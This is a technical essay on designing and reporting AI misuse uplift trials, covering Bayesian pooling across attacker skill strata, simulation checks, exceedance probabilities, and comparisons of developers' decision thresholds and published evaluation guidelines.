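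Hiding whole strata is still better than leaving out one person at a time, because it tests the step that matters, which is generalizing from one kind of person to another. The most informative stratum to hide is the most skilled one, because predicting specialists requires extrapolating beyond the data, while a middle tier can be interpolated from the tiers on either side. Failing this test would be a strong warning, but passing it in a small trial would be only weak evidence that the method works.

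The other check is to simulate the planned trial many times before recruiting anyone. The team:

1. chooses true success rates for every stratum with and without AI, including the strata it will not recruit;
2. simulates a trial of the planned size;
3. analyses it exactly as it intends to analyse the real one;
4. repeats this, say, 1,000 times, recording how far the estimates are from the truth and how often the intervals contain it.

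With only 100 repetitions, a method whose intervals contain the truth 95% of the time could easily show 91% or 99% coverage. The team should also simulate several versions of the truth, including some that break the model's assumptions, since a simulation that follows those assumptions will nearly always make the model look good.

The next table shows why. It shows how often the 95% interval for specialists would contain their true odds ratio, calculated with the approximate pooling formulas instead of simulated participants. The other three strata all have a true odds ratio of 2.2, and the model assumes a τ of 0.5 and treats the strata as exchangeable. The larger trial has ten times as many people in the same three strata.

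| Specialists' true odds ratio | Trial of 120 people | Trial of 1,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (same as the others) | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 (no uplift) | 93% | 99% |
| 0.5 (AI hinders them) | 43% | 2% |
| 10 (much more uplift) | 42% | 2% |

When specialists are similar to the other strata or moderately different, the intervals are reliable. When the specialists' odds ratio is 10, the small trial's interval misses it more than half the time, and the large trial's interval almost always does. The small trial does better only because its estimate varies more, so chance sometimes pushes the interval high enough to include 10. More volunteers from the same strata make the estimate more precise but don't remove its bias, as with Kawano and colleagues' 74,000 respondents.

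A team that finds this before the trial can still increase τ, add an uncertainty term for strata unlike the recruited ones, or spend part of the budget on recruiting ten or twenty skilled people instead of another hundred novices. It can also publish the simulation code so that sceptics can test the method under different assumptions about the truth.

Neither check can measure the true uplift among specialists. The closest substitute for an election would be a prediction published in advance and then tested by someone else. For example, before a trial with PhD students of the kind Active Site has suggested, an analyst could fit a model to the novice data and publish a predicted uplift with an interval. One accurate prediction would be weak evidence, but a series covering different skill levels and tasks would start to show how far uplift estimates from one group can be trusted for another.

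## Reporting the uncertainty to risk assessors

A fitted model produces several thousand posterior draws, but a risk assessor needs a shorter summary. An estimate with a credible interval gives a plausible range for the uplift in one stratum or in the whole population of attackers. An exceedance probability, the chance that uplift is above a stated threshold, is often more relevant to the assessor's decision. If the assessor has a larger risk model, the analyst can also provide the draws themselves.

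### Exceedance probabilities

To calculate an exceedance probability, the analyst counts the draws in which uplift is above the threshold and divides by the total. If 1,130 of 4,000 draws have an odds ratio above 3 for specialists, the probability is 28%.

The estimated uplift for the average attacker in the invented trial was 15.4 percentage points. With the attacker shares and the success rates without AI held fixed, the probability that the average uplift exceeds 10 points is about 71%. It falls to 52% for 15 points, 32% for 20 points and 5% for 30 points. A developer with a 15-point threshold who looked only at the estimate would conclude that uplift had crossed it, although the probability of that is only 52%.

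The trial data include no specialists, so their results show how much these probabilities can depend on the prior. The table gives the probability that the specialists' odds ratio is above each of three thresholds, for three values of the between-stratum spread τ.

| Specialists' odds ratio | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 57% | 49% | 45% |
| Above 3 | 21% | 28% | 33% |
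| Above 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 11% |

A threshold of 2 is close to the estimate under all three values of τ, so the probability of exceeding it stays near one half. A threshold of 8 is 3.1 posterior standard deviations from the estimate when τ is 0.1 but only 1.2 when τ is 1, which changes the probability by a factor of more than 100. The trial data barely distinguish these values of τ, so a statement about extreme uplift among specialists mostly reflects the prior.

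Misuse assessors care about extremes because a very large uplift for skilled attackers could do the most damage. When reporting the probability of such an uplift, an analyst should give the range across priors (here 0.1% to 11%) instead of the 3% in the middle. Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate by counting draws. With τ at 0.1, only three or four of 4,000 draws would have an odds ratio above 8, so the analyst needs many more draws or a formula.

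### A reporting table

A published estimate should show how much of it came from the stratum's own participants. The table does this for the invented trial. The main estimates use a τ of 0.5, and the last two columns give the lowest and highest values across τ settings of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

| Stratum | Participants | Raw odds ratio | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval | Weight on own data | Pooled odds ratio, other priors | Upper end of interval, other priors |
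|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80 | 2.67 | 2.3 | 0.96 to 5.5 | 49% | 2.2 to 2.4 | 4.8 to 6.2 |
| Some training | 32 | 2.14 | 2.0 | 0.70 to 5.9 | 32% | 2.0 to 2.1 | 4.8 to 7.0 |
| Professionals | 8 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.45 to 6.2 | 10% | 1.1 to 2.1 | 4.8 to 7.3 |
| Specialists | 0 | none | 2.0 | 0.48 to 8.2 | 0% | 1.7 to 2.1 | 4.9 to 20 |

The pooled odds ratios and their intervals look similar for all four strata. Exceedance probabilities alone would not distinguish the strata either, because the chance of an odds ratio above 3 is 27% for novices and 28% for specialists. Without the other columns, a reader could not tell that one of these two groups had 80 participants and the other had none.

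The gap between the raw and pooled odds ratios shows where pooling mattered most, and the last column shows where the prior did.

The weight on a stratum's own data also depends on τ, so a report that gives weights should state the τ used to calculate them. For novices, the weight is 4% when τ is 0.1 and 79% when τ is 1, although their estimate barely changes because their own result is close to the common mean.

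An assessor will also want each stratum's success rate with and without AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring harmful uplift, recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The AI-alone score is useful because it can show that participants aren't using all of the AI's ability. If the AI does much better alone than people do with it, attackers who learned to use it better might gain more than the participants did.

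### What the interval leaves out

The intervals in the table cover chance in the results and the variation between strata that a τ of 0.5 implies. Averaging over τ would add the uncertainty about τ itself, but several other sources of error would still lie outside the interval:

- The model may have the wrong form. The chance that specialists' odds ratio is above 3 is 28% if they are exchangeable with the other strata. It rises to 37% with an extra difference of typical size 1 between specialists and everyone else, and falls to 13% if uplift follows a straight line with skill. Changing the model therefore moves the answer more than changing τ from 0.1 to 1 did.
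- The attacker shares may be wrong. An interval for average uplift can include uncertain shares, but only as wide a range of shares as the experts thought of.
- Volunteers may differ from attackers who have the same recorded traits, and a larger trial would not reveal it.
- Newer AI systems may help more, as the agent that later solved RAND's hacking challenges suggests.

Murray and colleagues consider the last problem serious enough that they base their risk models on benchmarks, although they regard uplift studies and red-teaming as the most comprehensive evidence. Uplift studies are expensive, apply to a specific model and soon go out of date, whereas a benchmark is cheap to run on each new system. But experts then have to judge how a benchmark score translates into help for an attacker, which a trial measures directly for its participants.

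An analyst could widen the interval to cover some of these errors, as the extra component for specialists does. For most of them, though, nobody has data on how much to widen it, so a single very wide interval would mix measured uncertainty with guesses. It is clearer to publish the interval the model supports, list the errors it omits, and show how the result changes under one or two alternative assumptions about each.

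### Why a risk model needs the draws

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by simulation. In each run they draw one value for every uncertain quantity, such as the number of attackers or the chance of completing a step, and calculate the outcome from those values. Many runs give a distribution of outcomes. Posterior draws from an uplift trial can easily be used in such a simulation, one per run.

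Risk assessors who receive only the average success rate can miscalculate the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has three steps with the same success rate, which is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Using the average rate of 50% gives a 12.5% chance of completing all three steps. The true chance is 26%, the average of 0.8% (if the rate is 20%) and 51.2% (if it is 80%).

The error can also go the other way. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, and the chance of success at each is either 0% or 20%, again with equal probability. Using the average of 10% gives a 65% chance of at least one success. Calculating the chance for each possibility and then averaging gives 45%, because half the time no number of attempts would work. An assessor who receives only the average can't correct either error.

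The draws also preserve the correlation between the strata's errors. If a risk model drew each stratum's uplift separately, errors that should add up would cancel, and bad outcomes would look less likely than they are.

Even a simulation that uses draws can understate extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues warn that their distributions describe uncertainty about average values, not the full variation between cases, and recommend modelling extreme risks separately. Draws from a trial have the same limit because they describe the average success rate in a stratum, while the most dangerous attackers may be unusually able members of it.

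### Amazon's threshold rule

The study of attack planning by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon has the most explicit decision rule of the trials discussed so far. Its 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts who did not know which plans had AI help rated them. The researchers compared people who had AI from the start with people who had only the internet. They also compared plans before and after revision with AI. They call uplift material if, on at least one rating scale, both comparisons meet two conditions:

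- The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the scale's range, for example 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Only the radiological plans met this rule. Amazon then added training data aimed at the uplift it found, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The new version stayed below the thresholds. In chemistry, AI improved the operational side of existing plans but not their scientific quality, and this improvement did not count as material. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so requiring both to agree can hide a real improvement in one of them.

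The rule rightly requires a minimum difference, because a large enough trial can make a trivial one statistically significant. But the significance test makes small trials look reassuring, because they can easily miss a material effect. Each domain had about 45 people with AI from the start and about 90 without. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, that the correction covers 20 comparisons, and that AI truly improves plans by exactly the 10% that counts as material. The first comparison would reach significance on a given scale only about 39% of the time. AI has a better chance of qualifying because the rule considers several scales, but the requirement that the second comparison agree reduces that chance.

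Gupta and colleagues also used a reliability criterion, which compared the experts' average estimate of how likely AI-assisted plans were to succeed with the success rate of past plots. For mass casualties from radiological weapons, the threshold was 2%, based on one plot out of 42, which caused 50 casualties. The 95% interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 13%. The experts' average estimate was 21%, so uncertainty in the threshold probably did not affect the verdict. It could have for biological weapons, where the average estimate was 2.6% and the threshold was 4%. That threshold was based on four plots out of 89, which gives an interval of about 1% to 11%. This criterion also measures the quality of plans made with AI, not how much AI improved them.

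Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people partly because their existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. It would not do so in a randomized comparison, since both arms would contain skilled people. Their stronger reason is that most safety frameworks address whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts do not fit that description. An assessor who accepts that scope does not need an estimate for specialists, but one who worries about state programmes does.

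### How other developers decide

Other developers' rules are less exact. Gupta and colleagues compared their criteria with several published frameworks. Meta's framework refers to a "level of uplift" over textbooks, the internet and existing AI, and Anthropic's 2023 policy, since revised, used the word "significantly". An assessor can't tell from either phrase what to do with an interval that runs from 0 to 40 points.

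Published results vary just as much. Gupta and colleagues' review lists a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people per condition, which reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 as descriptive figures, and a 2024 OpenAI study of 100 people, which found at most mild uplift that was not significant after correction. The first gives an effect size with little indication of its precision, and a reader could easily take the second as evidence of no effect. Neither study covers the models those companies sell in October 2026.

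### What each rule does with a wide interval

The table applies five rules for deciding whether uplift among the novices in the invented trial exceeds 15 percentage points, to show how much the choice of rule matters. If 20% of these novices succeed without AI, their pooled uplift is 16 points, with an interval from −1 to +38.

| Uplift counts as above 15 points if | Verdict for novices | Effect of running a smaller trial |
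|---|---|---|
| The estimate is above 15 | Above (16) | Verdict depends more on chance |
| The estimate is above 15 and the interval excludes zero | Not above (lower end −1) | "Above" becomes less likely |
| The whole interval is above 15 | Not above (lower end −1) | "Above" becomes less likely |
| Any part of the interval is above 15 | Above (upper end 38) | "Above" becomes more likely |
| The probability of exceeding 15 is over 10% | Above (55%) | "Above" usually becomes more likely |

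The second rule, which resembles Amazon's, clears the AI system even though the model gives a 97% probability that AI helps novices at all and a 74% probability that it adds more than 10 points.

The last column shows who benefits from a weak trial. Suppose AI really raises success from 20% to 40%. A trial would find a statistically significant difference 29% of the time with 20 people per arm, about half the time with 40, and 98% of the time with 160. Under a rule that requires significance, a developer who wants to release a model is therefore better off with a smaller trial. Under either of the last two rules, the developer has to recruit more people to show that uplift is low, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the party that can reduce it.

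Those two rules will also flag harmless systems when trials are small, and evaluating every new model with hundreds of people would be slow and expensive. A developer could reasonably respond to a flag by first trying cheaper measures, such as stricter filters for the relevant topics, and running a larger trial only if those measures seriously burden users.

The 10% in the last rule should depend on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If C is the loss from adding unnecessary safeguards and L is the loss from missing real uplift, acting is worthwhile when the probability of real uplift is above C / (C + L). A 10% threshold therefore means that missing real uplift is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. This formula treats all real uplift as equally harmful, although uplift of 50 points would do more harm than uplift of 16. An analyst can avoid this simplification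 by calculating the expected loss directly from the draws.

### Fixing the rule before the trial

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's risk, and whether they had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. It also asks them to report uncertainty measures and describe any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results. Its scoring criteria cover benchmark tests, but these requirements suit uplift trials at least as well, because an analyst of a small trial has more choices that could change the answer.

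In one of its invented examples of such a commitment, the developer promises to raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that novices gain at least 30 percentage points. The example does not specify whether the 30 points applies to the estimate, one end of the interval, or a probability. For the novices in the invented trial, the estimate is well below 30 points, the upper end of the interval is above it, and the probability of exceeding it is 11%. A developer who registered only the number could still choose the interpretation after seeing the results.

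A threshold in percentage points also needs to fit the stratum. If 70% of specialists succeed without AI, their uplift can never exceed 30 points, so a higher threshold written for novices could never flag them. A threshold for skilled attackers could instead use the odds ratio or the remaining failure rate. Halving specialists' failure rate from 30% to 15% raises their success rate by only 15 points but gives an odds ratio of 2.4.

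*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It recommends setting a threshold for practical importance before the analysis, reporting effect sizes with intervals and τ², and distinguishing the target population from the sample. For novel claims that AI has an effect, it recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%.

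That stricter threshold suits a company claiming that its product makes workers more productive. A misuse assessor who required it before acting would miss real uplift more often. In the example where AI raises success from 20% to 40%, a trial with 40 people per arm would reach significance at the 5% level about half the time, but at the 0.5% level only about 21% of the time. The guidelines advise against such a use. They treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", and warn that a non-significant result does not imply no effect.

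They also suggest equivalence testing for claims that an effect is small. In an equivalence test, researchers must show that the data rule out any effect larger than a stated size, so a wide interval counts against the claim. If 20% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 90 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 15 percentage points, with a one-sided 5% error rate. That is the sample needed for a single stratum, and it is already larger than either arm of Active Site's trial.

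The guidelines include a template for stating a result. It covers the population, the task, the AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison group and the study period, and adds that wider claims need more evidence. Results for novices fit the template easily, but an estimate for specialists doesn't, because no specialists took part in the trial. Under the guidelines, a claim that doesn't fit is likely to be overreach. For an empty stratum, the report could instead say, "No specialists took part. If their uplift differs from the other groups' by as much as we assumed, their odds ratio is probably between 0.5 and 8."

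Some details of a misuse trial are too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The posterior draws are just success rates, so a developer could usually publish them even if the tasks have to stay secret.

The guidelines have not yet had a systematic community review or a pilot, and nobody has tested whether following them improves trials. But fixing decision rules in advance is a long-standing practice in medicine and takes a developer little effort.

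### The objection that a probability invites false confidence

Even with all these precautions, a critic could object to publishing the 28%, because readers tend to forget the conditions attached to a number and a developer could quote whichever probability suits it.

Murray and colleagues defend quantitative risk estimates on the grounds that they are easier to check against outcomes than qualitative ones. A developer may predict that AI will "significantly" increase attacks, and almost any outcome would fit. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, the modelers have to review their assumptions. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where US regulators require that certain catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

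The comparison with aviation only partly helps, because airlines fly enough hours to reveal a badly wrong estimate, but nobody will observe enough specialist attackers to check an estimate of 28%. Using numbers can still reveal disagreement between experts before any attack happens. One expert might call specialists' uplift "possible but unlikely" and mean 3%, while another might use the same words and mean 30%.

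Analysts can reduce false precision by publishing a range. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large study of social and behavioural research in which independent analysts reanalysed the same data. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original. An uplift estimate that depends heavily on its prior is unlikely to be more stable than those estimates. For extreme outcomes, a range spanning orders of magnitude represents the uncertainty better than a single percentage.

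Assessors can then check whether the range affects the decision. If a developer acts when the chance of an odds ratio above 3 exceeds 10%, it would act for specialists under all three values of τ (21%, 28% and 33%) and under the model that is linear in skill (13%), so assessors do not need to agree on the exact probability. If the developer acts only when the chance of an odds ratio above 8 exceeds 10%, the decision depends on τ, because only the largest value gives a probability that high (11%). The report should then state that the trial cannot settle the question, and the developer has to decide whether to recruit specialists, add safeguards anyway or accept a risk it has not measured.
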